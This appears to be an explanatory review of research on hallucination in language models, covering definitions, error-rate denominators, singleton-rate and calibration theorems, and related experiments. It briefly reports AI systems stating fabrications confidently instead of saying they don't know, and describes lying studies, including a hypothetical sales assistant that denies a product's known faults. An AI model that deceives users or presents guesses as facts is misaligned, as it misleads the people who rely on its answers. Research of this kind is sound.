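# Necessary conditions for truthful generation in language models

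## What counts as fabrication, and what a necessary condition is

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to each word that might come next (strictly, to each token, which is a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all work this way. Most of what they write about well-known matters is right, but they also produce falsehoods in the same fluent, assured prose. Researchers call this hallucination or fabrication, interchangeably. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked these three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied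 that it did not know.

Developers build language models in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts each next word well across an enormous body of text, in which no sentences are marked true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the consequence with pets. Misspellings disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but a pet's birthday follows none, so a model whose training text lacks the date can at best produce a plausible one. A theorem turns this into a minimum error rate for rare facts. In post-training, developers adjust the model further with sample dialogues, feedback and rewards. This stage turns a model that continues text into an assistant, and it can teach the model to answer "I don't know".

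### Definitions that disagree

The word "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means a perception without a stimulus. In computing it used to have a fairly narrow meaning. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee et al., 2022) gives the standard definition as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". That suits translation and summarization, where the system works from a source text. Someone who asks a chatbot who won a Nobel Prize provides no source, and researchers gradually extended the word to cover statements that conflict with facts about the world.

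Factuality is a statement's agreement with the world, and faithfulness is its agreement with a given source, such as a document that the user pastes in. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give an example of a reply that has one property but not the other. A model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", and the user asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is factual but unfaithful, so a researcher who works on summarization would mark it as a hallucination, while one who works on general question answering would not. Liu and colleagues want every test to state what it treats as the truth, how much of that the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

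Definitions of hallucination disagree even when there is a source to check the output against. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) applies published schemes to several outputs from a simple task, in which a system must put three facts about a restaurant into a sentence: it is a restaurant, it is Italian, and it is cheap. Under one scheme, an output contains a hallucination if it does not follow from the input, and an omission if the input does not follow from it. "A veggie restaurant" and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" therefore get the same label, though only the second contradicts the input. The scheme of Ji and colleagues separates contradictions from claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. But it gives the same label to "a veggie restaurant" and "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", although the second adds a detail and drops nothing.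 These errors carry different risks for a diner, and the differences matter more when the reader is a patient relying on medical text.

Van Deemter's solution is to classify outputs by their logical relation to the input, as too weak, too strong, independent of it, or contradicting it. He says this works fully only when the task is to express everything in the input. An open question provides no such input, so the evaluator must determine whether the answer is objectively true, and he thinks it optimistic to assume that this is always possible.

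This criticism does only limited damage to a theory of hallucination, because the theorems start from a set of statements already divided into valid ones and errors. Kalai and colleagues say they do this to avoid the difficulties of defining hallucination. The criticism does apply to measurement, where someone has to decide which statements count as errors.

The literature is also unclear about how hallucination relates to uncertainty. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five major venues with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

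A hallucination can be defined as a plausible, specific statement, presented as fact, that is false or has no support. This definition fits both the theory and most users' complaints. It excludes gibberish, vague answers such as "sometime in autumn", fiction, and guesses that the system labels as guesses. It includes unsupported statements that happen to be true. A model that invents a birthday will be right about one time in 365, but the correct date has no more support than the wrong ones. Most tests can't detect this and score the lucky date as correct.

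### Falsehoods with other causes

Read literally, that definition also takes in some falsehoods with quite different origins. They need separating, because what prevents one need not prevent another.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it, and inaccuracy as having a false belief. A model's "belief" here is the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward another. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, draw the same distinction with the example of a sales assistant that has full information about a product's faults but denies them to close the sale. Better knowledge would not make that assistant honest. In Ren and colleagues' tests, models with more training compute held more accurate beliefs but were not more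 honest.

In a reasoning slip, the prompt contains all the information the model needs, but the model processes it incorrectly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, reached the correct answer of 1 by spelling the word letter by letter, without any new information.

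A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training text. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) traced models' errors back to training text and sorted them by whether the text contained the correct fact, an incorrect one, or neither. When models recommended software packages that do not exist, the training text often contained the false names. When models got US senators' colleges wrong, the text often contained the right answer. The researchers used "fabrication" in a stricter sense, only for errors where the text contained neither the fact nor the falsehood. Theorists usually exclude copied falsehoods by assuming that the training text has no errors. This assumption favors the model, since Kalai and colleagues expect real, noisy text to push error rates higher.

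The last related kind of error is an error about a document that the user supplied, which is a failure of faithfulness. In summarization, Ravichander and colleagues count a claim that the document does not support as a hallucination even if it is true.

### Is "guess" the better word?

Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, a March 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that the word "hallucination" makes models look deranged when they are doing something ordinary. A student who knows nothing about the cotton gin could still write a confident exam essay on it, citing an invented historian, and if wrong answers aren't penalized, this can only gain marks. Students mostly refrain out of embarrassment. Models have no embarrassment, and Alexander says their training rewards right guesses without punishing wrong ones. He first wanted to call the fabrications lies,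 because researchers have seen features related to deception active inside models as they fabricate. Friends talked him out of it, on the grounds that the model is giving its best guess rather than hiding a better answer.

His account of training is slightly wrong. As one reader pointed out on Astral Codex Ten, pretraining penalizes a model according to how little probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so putting probability on wrong words increases the penalty. The exam analogy fits tests that score only right answers much better than it fits pretraining. Other readers doubted that a model "knows" it is guessing, and several preferred "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive. Kim and colleagues use that term more narrowly, for errors that survive every rewording of the question. They call an error a "semantic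 illusion" if some rewording recovers the right answer. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of the terminology, proposes replacing "hallucination" with "fact fabrication".

"Guess" describes the mechanism well when the fact is missing from the training text. It fits the senators' colleges less well, because those facts were in the training text. It also leaves out that the model doesn't label the guess as one, which causes the harm, since a labeled guess misleads hardly anyone.

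### One test, three error rates

An abstention is an explicit refusal to give a definite answer, such as "I don't know". Coverage is the share of questions a system answers instead of abstaining, though the word can also mean the set of those questions. Hedged replies fall between answers and abstentions. Kim and colleagues count "I am not sure but maybe…" as an abstention, while Liu and colleagues would treat "70% likely" as a claim about a probability and judge it as one.

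Suppose a system faces 100 questions, gets 60 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 25. Its coverage is 75%, but its error rate depends on the denominator. A second system gets 80 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 8. Its error rate is lower than the first system's as a share of all questions (12% against 15%) or of attempted questions (13% against 20%), but higher as a share of the questions not answered correctly (60% against 37.5%).

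| Wrong answers as a share of | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 15/100 = 15% | 12/100 = 12% |
| Answers given | 15/75 = 20% | 12/92 = 13% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 15/40 = 37.5% | 12/20 = 60% |

The second system is better on the first two rows and far worse on the third. All three rows are valid measures. Falsehoods as a share of all questions show how often a user will encounter one, and as a share of answers given, they show how far to trust an answer the system has given. Falsehoods as a share of questions not answered correctly show only what the system does when it lacks the right answer.

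Researchers use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) defines it as wrong answers divided by all questions, and separately reports the share of questions answered. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) instead divide wrong answers by all questions not answered fully correctly. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of medical assistants, in effect does the same. The choice of denominator can change the rate substantially. OpenAI lists one of its models as wrong on 26% of the questions in a factual test, but the model abstained on 52%, so more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. The unit can vary too, since Ravichander and colleagues split each response into claims and count those. A published hallucination rate can't be compared with others unless its denominator is given.

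### From impossibility to necessity

A necessary condition is something that every system meeting a stated goal must have, under stated assumptions. A sufficient condition guarantees the goal. To give people's birthdays correctly more often than chance, a system needs some access to the dates, whether from training text, a database or the person asking. That access is necessary but not sufficient, as the example of the senators' colleges showed.

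Necessary conditions often come from impossibility theorems. If no system can have property A, property B and zero errors all at once, then lacking at least one of A and B is a necessary condition for zero errors. Kalai and colleagues interpret their own result this way. They show that a model whose probabilities match those of its training source (in a sense called calibration) must make errors on facts that follow no pattern, so a model that never errs on such facts cannot be calibrated.

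Results of this kind can apply broadly. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, treat a language model as any procedure that turns training text into probabilities over statements, so their conclusions could apply to architectures not yet invented. But the conclusions hold only under the theorem's assumptions. A theorem about facts without a pattern doesn't limit how accurately a model can spell, because spelling follows patterns. The theorem alone also doesn't determine whether to give up A or B.

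A system can easily avoid all errors if it doesn't have to do anything else. Kalai and colleagues mention one system that always outputs "I don't know" and another that repeats random passages from an error-free training text. Neither system consults documents, checks its claims or has any internal signal of what it knows, so none of these is a necessary condition for avoiding fabrication alone.

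Every claim of necessity therefore needs a stated requirement of usefulness, strong enough to exclude both systems. A minimum coverage requirement excludes the system that always abstains. A scoring rule alone may not, since Jackson and colleagues note that a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth of 36 on their index. To exclude the repeater, we must require answers that address the question, or true statements that the training text does not contain. How strict the requirement is matters too. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which gives the chemical symbol for gold, adds 3 and 8, and abstains on everything else. It never fabricates, and it is useful to someone who asks only questions it can answer.

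Saying that a model "reliably" avoids errors can mean at least three things. It can mean that the model never makes an error, on any input. It can mean that errors are rare, in the sense that their probability can be made as low as one likes over the questions people actually ask. Or it can mean that the error rate stays below a chosen limit, such as 1% of answers given. Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, illustrate the difference between "never" and "rarely" by noting that computers are extremely useful even though there are uncountably many functions they cannot compute. A proof that every system fails on some question rules out "never" but not the two weaker goals. A condition that is necessary for "never" may therefore not be necessary for a system that only has to stay under 1%.

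For example, a testable claim of necessity is that, under specified assumptions, every system that answers at least 75% of questions and gets fewer than 1% of its answers wrong must have property X. On the 100-question test above, a system that answered 75 questions would have to get all of them right to meet that standard. The test would also be far too small to confirm that a system meets the standard, since one with a true error rate of 3% would get through 75 answers without a mistake about one time in ten.

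## Rare facts: why a model that imitates its training text must guess

The most fully worked-out theorem of this kind concerns facts that follow no pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" predicts well, but a program that writes whole sentences of this sort with the same probabilities will mostly describe lunches that never happened. The theorem gives a minimum rate for such false statements.

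### Estimating what the training text leaves out

Suppose a training text contains 1,000 statements of fact, counting repeats, and 200 of them state a fact that appears nowhere else in the text. The singleton rate is then 20%. The missing mass is the chance that one more statement drawn from the same source states a fact absent from the training text. The singleton rate is a good estimate of the missing mass.

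To see why, we can remove one of the 1,000 statements at random and treat it as the new draw. The other 999 lack its fact only if that fact was a singleton, which happens 200 times in 1,000. Using 1,000 statements instead of 999 hardly changes the answer, since on average the singleton rate and the missing mass differ by at most 1/n, where n is the number of training statements. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. It works however common or rare the individual facts are, but it requires the new statement to come from the same source as the old ones.

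The 200 singletons are in the training text, so a model with a perfect memory would get them right. Their number matters because it helps estimate how many facts the text lacks. If many obituaries appear exactly once in a sample of the web, many others are probably missing from it.

### From missing facts to invented ones

Kalai and Vempala assume that the world is drawn at random, which determines which statements are true and how often people write each one. The n training documents are then drawn independently from what people write. Each document contains at most one fact, and none contains a falsehood. True statements are sparse, meaning that false ones vastly outnumber them, as they do for lunches. The facts are also "regular", which means that, given the training text, all the statements it doesn't contain are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. For example,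 if the text doesn't mention Alexa's lunch on Tuesday, tuna is no likelier than salmon.

The theorem also refers to distributional calibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among statements to which it gives the same probability, that probability equals their average probability in the source. A model that matches the source exactly meets this weak requirement, but so does one that knows nothing and gives every statement the same probability. Miscalibration measures how far a model is from being calibrated, on a scale from 0 to 1.

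Under these assumptions, with probability at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The argument starts from the missing mass, which is the probability the source gives to facts that the training text lacks. If the missing mass is 20%, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to statements it has not seen. Giving seen and unseen statements the same probability would barely reduce that share, because each seen statement would absorb only about as much as an average unseen one had, which is almost nothing. The model also cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

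The two correction terms can be large enough to make the bound uninformative. With 1,000 training statements, 7/√n is 0.22, which alone exceeds the singleton rate in the example. With ten million, it is 0.002. The sparsity term is negligible for lunches, but a birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 300/364, or 0.82. At this confidence level, the 2024 bound is therefore uninformative for birthdays unless more than 82% of the training facts are singletons.

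Nobody can prove a much higher bound in general. Kalai and Vempala describe a procedure that memorizes the training facts, repeats one of them 80% of the time, and picks an unseen statement at random the other 20%. It would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at most 20% of the time.

### Using a model as a fact checker

This first theorem covers only text that a model produces unprompted. Kalai and colleagues extended it to questions and abstentions by proving a more general result. Any model that assigns probabilities to texts can also classify them, by labeling a text valid if its probability is above some threshold and an error otherwise. If the model classifies texts poorly, it must also generate errors.

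To state the result, divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. The source never produces errors. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates is in E. The classifier takes a test in which half the items are texts from the source and half are errors picked uniformly from E. It labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Its misclassification rate on this test is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Finally, δ is a calibration gap: the difference between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often the source does. Then

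err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof covers the two ways the classifier can go wrong. If it accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|. This is more than twice the error's weight in the test, so the error counts at least double in err. The classifier may also reject valid texts. Suppose the source produces texts below the threshold 30% of the time. They are all valid, so they make up 15% of the test, and the classifier gets every one wrong. If δ is zero, the model also produces texts below the threshold 30% of the time. Valid texts can account for only a little of this, at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

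For example, suppose the source mentions 1,000 people equally often and the model has learned 800 of their birthdays. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. For the other 200 people, the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so each statement has a probability of 1/365,000. This is just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects all of these statements, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 carry 10% of the weight in the test, so err_iiv is 0.10. The model and the source both produce the 800 learned birthdays 80% of the time, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.10 − 1/364, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

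If the model instead answers "1 January" for all 200 strangers, it gives each of these statements a probability well above the threshold. All of the texts it produces are then above the threshold, compared with only about 80% of the source's. The gap δ rises to about 0.2 and the lower bound falls to about zero. But the model is still wrong about nearly all of the 200, so losing calibration allows a low error rate but does not guarantee one.

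For questions whose answers follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that again uses the singleton rate:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/(smallest number of wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with 99% probability. For birthdays, the second term is 2/364, or about half a percent, instead of 82%. With 100 million training examples, the third term is about 1.5%. If the singleton rate is 20%, a model with no calibration gap then has an error rate of at least 18%.

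Kalai and colleagues prove this by supposing that a missing birthday is picked at random after training. They can do so because the training text contains nothing about the date. No training method could have anticipated it, so on average the classifier does no better than a coin toss on that person's dates, whatever the model has learned. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works inside.

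### Why grammar and capitals escape

Grammar, like spelling, follows patterns, so a model that has learned them can judge sentences it has never seen. Its misclassification rate on grammar is close to zero, so the bound is too. The same goes for arithmetic. Perhaps nobody had ever written down that 17 is less than 252,395, but anyone who knows the rule can state it without risking an error.

No rule predicts that Australia's capital is Canberra, but a model rarely has to guess capitals because its training text repeats them many times. Almost none appear only once, so the singleton rate is practically zero and there is hardly any missing mass.

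Escaping the bound doesn't guarantee accuracy. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s chose each word based only on the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", which doesn't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Kalai and colleagues show that when the prompts are equally divided between "she" and "he", the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

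Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, even though publications should have a low singleton rate because they appear on home pages, CVs and indexes. Both papers suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text. If so, these errors can be fixed without new information.

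### Testing the premises

Cleaning up the training text does not remove the bound, because the theorems already assume that it contains no falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues' bound for questions still holds if we add examples of "I don't know" to the training text. A model that imitates its source will abstain on each question about as often as the source does, but people write "I don't know" when they themselves don't know. Someone writing an obituary knows the date of birth, so a model that imitates obituaries will supply a date whether or not it has learned the correct one. The proof includes a calibrated model that matches the source's abstention rate on every question and still has an error rate close to the singleton rate.

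The assumption that facts are regular is harder to defend, because real facts often leave clues. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that without clues a model could almost never state a truth it had not seen. The paper allows for a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training text makes plausible. If half of these statements are true, a model that draws on them will produce one discovery for each falsehood.

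To test this, they trained two open models to propose chemical formulas, and counted a discovery when a model named a material that entered a database only after the snapshot used for training. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared just once, from 0 to 100%. Discoveries rose with that share, and so did hallucinations on unseen materials from the same snapshot as the training data. When they repeated the training data three or five times, calibration error still rose with the share of singletons, but discoveries no longer did. This tests the theorem only loosely, because the singletons were combinations of elements and not individual facts. Still, it suggests that clues make a guess more likely to be right without removing the need to guess. Das and Srivastava approach the same problem through innovation, the rate at which a model produces statements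 absent from its training data.

The remaining premise is calibration. There is reason to expect it after pretraining because pretraining minimizes the loss, the penalty for poor predictions. Kalai and colleagues show that if the probabilities of all texts above the threshold are multiplied by a common factor, and all probabilities are then rescaled to sum to one, the loss changes at a rate whose size is exactly δ. If δ is not zero, some small adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument assumes a model flexible enough to make this adjustment, which a large network presumably is.

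A model can predict text well without being calibrated. Kalai and Vempala imagine a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It hallucinates less than 1% of the time. Its loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is tiny compared with the information in a long document. Further pretraining would remove the "yay", because that lowers the loss.

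Post-training can make a more useful change of the same sort by moving probability from invented dates to "I don't know" where the source would have given a date. This gives up distributional calibration, so the lower bound falls. Kalai and colleagues see no reason in principle why post-training could not eliminate hallucination, though they argue that tests that give no credit for abstaining discourage it.

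### Two senses of calibration

A truthful model need not have unreliable confidence, because "calibration" has two meanings. Distributional calibration compares the model's probabilities with those of its source, whereas confidence calibration compares the model's confidence with how often it is right. If a model's confidence is calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right.

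A model that gives each possible date for the stranger's birthday a probability of 1/365 has excellent confidence calibration, since each date is right one time in 365. If it has to name a date, it will almost certainly be wrong. Suppose it instead abstains whenever its best answer has less than a 90% chance of being right. Its confidence is exactly as accurate as before, but it loses distributional calibration because it now says "I don't know" where the source would give a date. It needs good confidence calibration to determine when to abstain.

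The empirical evidence mostly concerns confidence. A graph from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, reprinted by Kalai and Vempala and also by Kalai and colleagues, shows that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions match its success rate closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that the graph measures a different kind of calibration from their own, which they say is computationally intractable to evaluate for many models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports tests of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of questions, measuring calibration over the meanings of answers instead of their exact wording. Pretrained models, even small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but post-training or letting a model reason before it answered could break this calibration.

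These results make it plausible that pretrained models are close to distributional calibration too, but they don't measure it. They also show that post-training can damage confidence calibration, a loss that the theorems don't require.

### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

The singleton rate of a commercial model's training text is hard to change, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained small models on data they controlled. They began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training data were facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate from 0 to 100% by changing how often facts repeated. Each model learned from 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 of its own.

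As the singleton rate rose, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. If these models had been perfectly calibrated, the bound would have required nearly 100% at the highest singleton rate. But miscalibration also rose with the singleton rate, so the bound allowed the lower figure. Miao and Kearns also found that the relationship varied considerably between kinds of model, so the theorem gives a minimum rate of false statements but doesn't predict the actual rate.

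They then deliberately made the models miscalibrated by counting some training examples an extra time. Doing this for 312 of 5,000 statements, about 6%, halved the hallucination rate in some cases, while the singleton rate of the original data stayed the same. Doing it for every statement returned the hallucination rate to its original level, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

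The next experiments used 10,000 invented biographies and four older transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2. In the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training cut hallucination by about 40%. Accuracy on direct prompts for a person's details stayed roughly where it was before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but hallucination stayed high.

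In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repeating examples late in training instead increased hallucination. Repeating them early cut it by 8–10%, and doing both had little or no effect in any of the four models. The theorem doesn't predict this reversal but is consistent with it, since a miscalibrated model can put its extra probability on either true or false statements.

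Miao and Kearns measured hallucination as the share of falsehoods in text that the model produced unprompted, so a model can lower that share by repeating the biographies it has seen most often. This is a mild version of the useless system that only recites its training text, and it doesn't help someone who asks about a person outside the favored 5%. Miao and Kearns warn that their method may bias a model toward the repeated facts.

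### Rare and common facts in larger models

Measurements of larger models show how errors depend on how common a fact is, though they can't isolate the singleton rate. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 scientific papers and asked for the authors, with no web search. They used a paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often it appears in training text, after checking that highly cited papers appear more often in two open collections of such text. Their error rate is the share of distinct names across the model's list and the real one that appear in only one of them.

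| Model | Papers with 0–2 citations | Most-cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | over 98% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 98% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 98% | 17% |

Papers with at most two citations made up 37% of the 1.9 million in the full collection. After adjusting for field, year, number of authors and other factors, Zhong and colleagues found that the odds of an error fell by about a third with each doubling of citations.

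The models had no option to decline, so these figures don't show how often an assistant would give false names when it could decline. Missing mass also doesn't explain all the errors. When GPT-4o had to choose the right author list from four, it scored 79% on the least-cited papers after a correction for lucky guesses. It still did far better than chance when the wrong lists differed from the right one by a single real collaborator. This suggests that GPT-4o had often learned something about the authors but could not produce their names unaided. Nor does missing mass explain the 17–36% error rates on the most famous papers.

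Other tests show the same gradient. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which is mainly about copyright, includes a test in which Llama 3.1 70B wrote biographies. The share of correct claims was substantially lower for rarely mentioned people than for frequently mentioned ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist and reports that the models behave much as they do with rare concepts. There are no facts to recall about an invented concept, so a model can avoid fabrication only by declining to describe it as real.

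### What a system must do about unsupported facts

Rearranging the bound for questions gives a necessary condition for a low error rate. Suppose birthdays have a singleton rate of 20% and there are 100 million training examples. If a model gives a wrong date in fewer than 1% of its replies, its calibration gap δ must be at least 17 percentage points. A model of any architecture that achieves this error rate using only its training text must depart that far from imitating the text.

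The most obvious way for a model to depart from imitation is to abstain where its training text would have given an answer. It can also favor well-supported statements, as Miao and Kearns's method does, but that can't supply a birthday that the text lacks. To answer correctly, the system needs information from outside the training text, such as a document that gives the date. Kalai and Vempala note that hallucination is statistically unnecessary when the facts are in the prompt. A database built from the training text would help with authors that a model recognizes but cannot recall, though it would not contain the missing birthday.

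A system that rarely errs on arbitrary facts with little support in its training text must therefore abstain, depart from imitation in some other way, or get the information from elsewhere. This condition applies only to questions that resemble the training source and whose answers follow no pattern. Meeting it is not sufficient, since the model that always answers "1 January" departs from imitation and still errs often.

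## New statements: what a learner must assume about the facts

A model can give up distributional calibration and still fabricate, as the one that always answers "1 January" does. Das and Srivastava keep most of the assumptions behind the Kalai–Vempala theorem but drop calibration. They argue that to stop fabricating, a model must also give up innovation, which means producing statements that its training text does not contain.

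### Why new statements are mostly false

Let U be the set of statements missing from the training text, and |U| its size. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements, seen or unseen. The innovation rate, g(U), is the probability that the model produces a statement from U. The hallucination rate, g(H), is the probability that it produces a false statement.

The training text contains no falsehoods, so any false statement the model produces must be new. This means g(H) can never exceed g(U).

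The converse requires two of the Kalai–Vempala assumptions. Truths must be sparse, meaning that K is much smaller than |U|, and facts must be regular, meaning that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Suppose the model gives nonzero probability to an unseen statement y, and let q be the chance that y is true. Every unseen statement has the same chance, so the expected number of unseen truths is |U| × q. This can't exceed K, so q is at most K/|U|. So y is false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, and if it is false, the model hallucinates.

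This proves only that the model hallucinates sometimes, which is a weak conclusion. As Kalai and Vempala point out, language models commonly give every possible text some probability, however small, so the rate is what matters. For any δ between K/|U| and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

The argument above also shows that, on average, at most a fraction K/|U| of the model's new output is true, and the rest is false. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the true fraction reaches K/(δ|U|) is at most δ.

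Suppose there are at most K = 1,000 true statements and |U| = 1,000,000 unseen ones, and 30% of the model's output is new. If δ = 0.05, then K/(δ|U|) = 1,000/50,000 = 0.02. With probability at least 0.95, the hallucination rate is therefore at least 0.3 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.294.

The size of the training text does not appear in this bound. Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound uses the same two assumptions but contains a term that grows with the number of training statements, and in this example it becomes uninformative once there are 50. Their bound therefore left open the possibility that a large enough training text would remove the problem. Under the new bound, more text helps only if it makes the model innovate less.

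Kalai and Vempala treat a text that makes no factual claim as already seen. Shifting probability from invented dates to "I don't know" therefore lowers the innovation rate, but shifting it to a single invented date, such as "1 January", does not.

### An experiment with customer reviews

Das and Srivastava tested the relationship on n-gram models, which choose each word based only on the n − 1 words before it. They began with the invented biographies that Miao and Kearns had used. The innovation and hallucination rates were exactly equal, as one might expect for data with so little structure.

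They then trained models with n from 2 to 7 on 2,350 short customer reviews. They labeled about 900 of the generated texts by hand for whether each could be a review, and asked four large language models a similar question. For every judge, the share of texts that failed closely tracked the share that were new. This held even when they counted a text as new only if no training review was very close to it in meaning.

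I doubt this tells us much about large models. The judges decided whether a text was a review, not whether it was true, so "the battery died within a week" passes even if the battery never died. An n-gram model tends to produce garbled text when it departs from its training data, so its new texts and its failed texts are largely the same. A current chatbot could write a thousand reviews with an innovation rate near 100% and a failure rate near zero. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models.

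Exact wording is also a poor measure of innovation. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) reports that generated sequences of more than six words almost never appeared in the training text. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) reports that human text written after the training data was collected contained more new sequences of over four words than the models' text did.

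In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) measured novelty by comparing the meaning of output from two families of small models with the models' entire pretraining text. Because nonsense would also count as novel, they kept only correct answers in their tests on mathematics and factual questions, and measured how novel those were. Novelty cannot be used as a measure of error if a model can produce new answers that are correct.

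### Choosing between two models

Das and Srivastava assume that nothing distinguishes an unseen truth from an unseen falsehood. In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) instead ask what a learner must know about the facts to avoid hallucinating, even if all its training text is true.

Their first example can be put in terms of birthdays. Two lists give birthdays for the same 100 people and disagree about every one. One list is entirely correct. A learner must choose between two models, each of which recites one of the lists, but its training text consists of true statements about rivers. Whatever procedure the learner follows, it will choose one of the models at least half the time. If that model has the wrong list, then at least half the time the learner chooses a model that is always wrong, although one that is always right was available.

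Wu and colleagues concede that this example is "fairly pathological", since rivers carry no information about birthdays. Their main impossibility theorem uses training text that overlaps with both models. It splits the possible statements into two enormous halves and assigns one to each model, which produces every statement in its half with equal probability. In one possible world, every statement in the first half is true, along with a sparse random subset of the second. In the other world, every statement in the second half is true, along with a sparse random subset of the first. The source of the training text draws equally often on the true statements in each half.

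Repeats could reveal which half contains only scattered truths. But if there are enough of those truths, a training text of n statements will probably contain no repeats, and so will look the same in both worlds. Several million scattered truths are enough when n is 1,000. A learner restricted to these two models will therefore choose the wrong one more than a third of the time in at least one of the worlds, and practically everything the wrong model produces is false. Collecting more text doesn't help, because there is a pair of worlds like this for any amount of text.

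This is surprising because learners can usually choose well from a finite set of models. A standard guarantee is that the chosen model's distance from the source is at most three times the best available model's distance, plus a small error. Distance runs from 0 to 1. In this example the better model is 0.5 away, so the guarantee allows a distance of 1.5, which is more than any model can have.

Wu and colleagues prove that true training text and the availability of a truthful model don't guarantee that a learner will find that model. They summarize the result as showing that learning without hallucination is impossible from training data alone, which I think is too strong. The theorem covers learners that must return a model from a given class, and it shows that learning without hallucination is impossible for some classes of two models. A real neural network can represent far more models,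 perhaps including some that abstain or recite their training text. A learner that can return any model can avoid errors by returning one that only recites the training text, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

### What prior knowledge can do

Wu and colleagues rule out recitation by requiring the model to be at least as informative as the source of its training text. One of their measures of information is the share of output that lies outside the training text, which is the same as the innovation rate. They then assume the learner knows in advance that the true set of facts belongs to a particular family of candidate sets.

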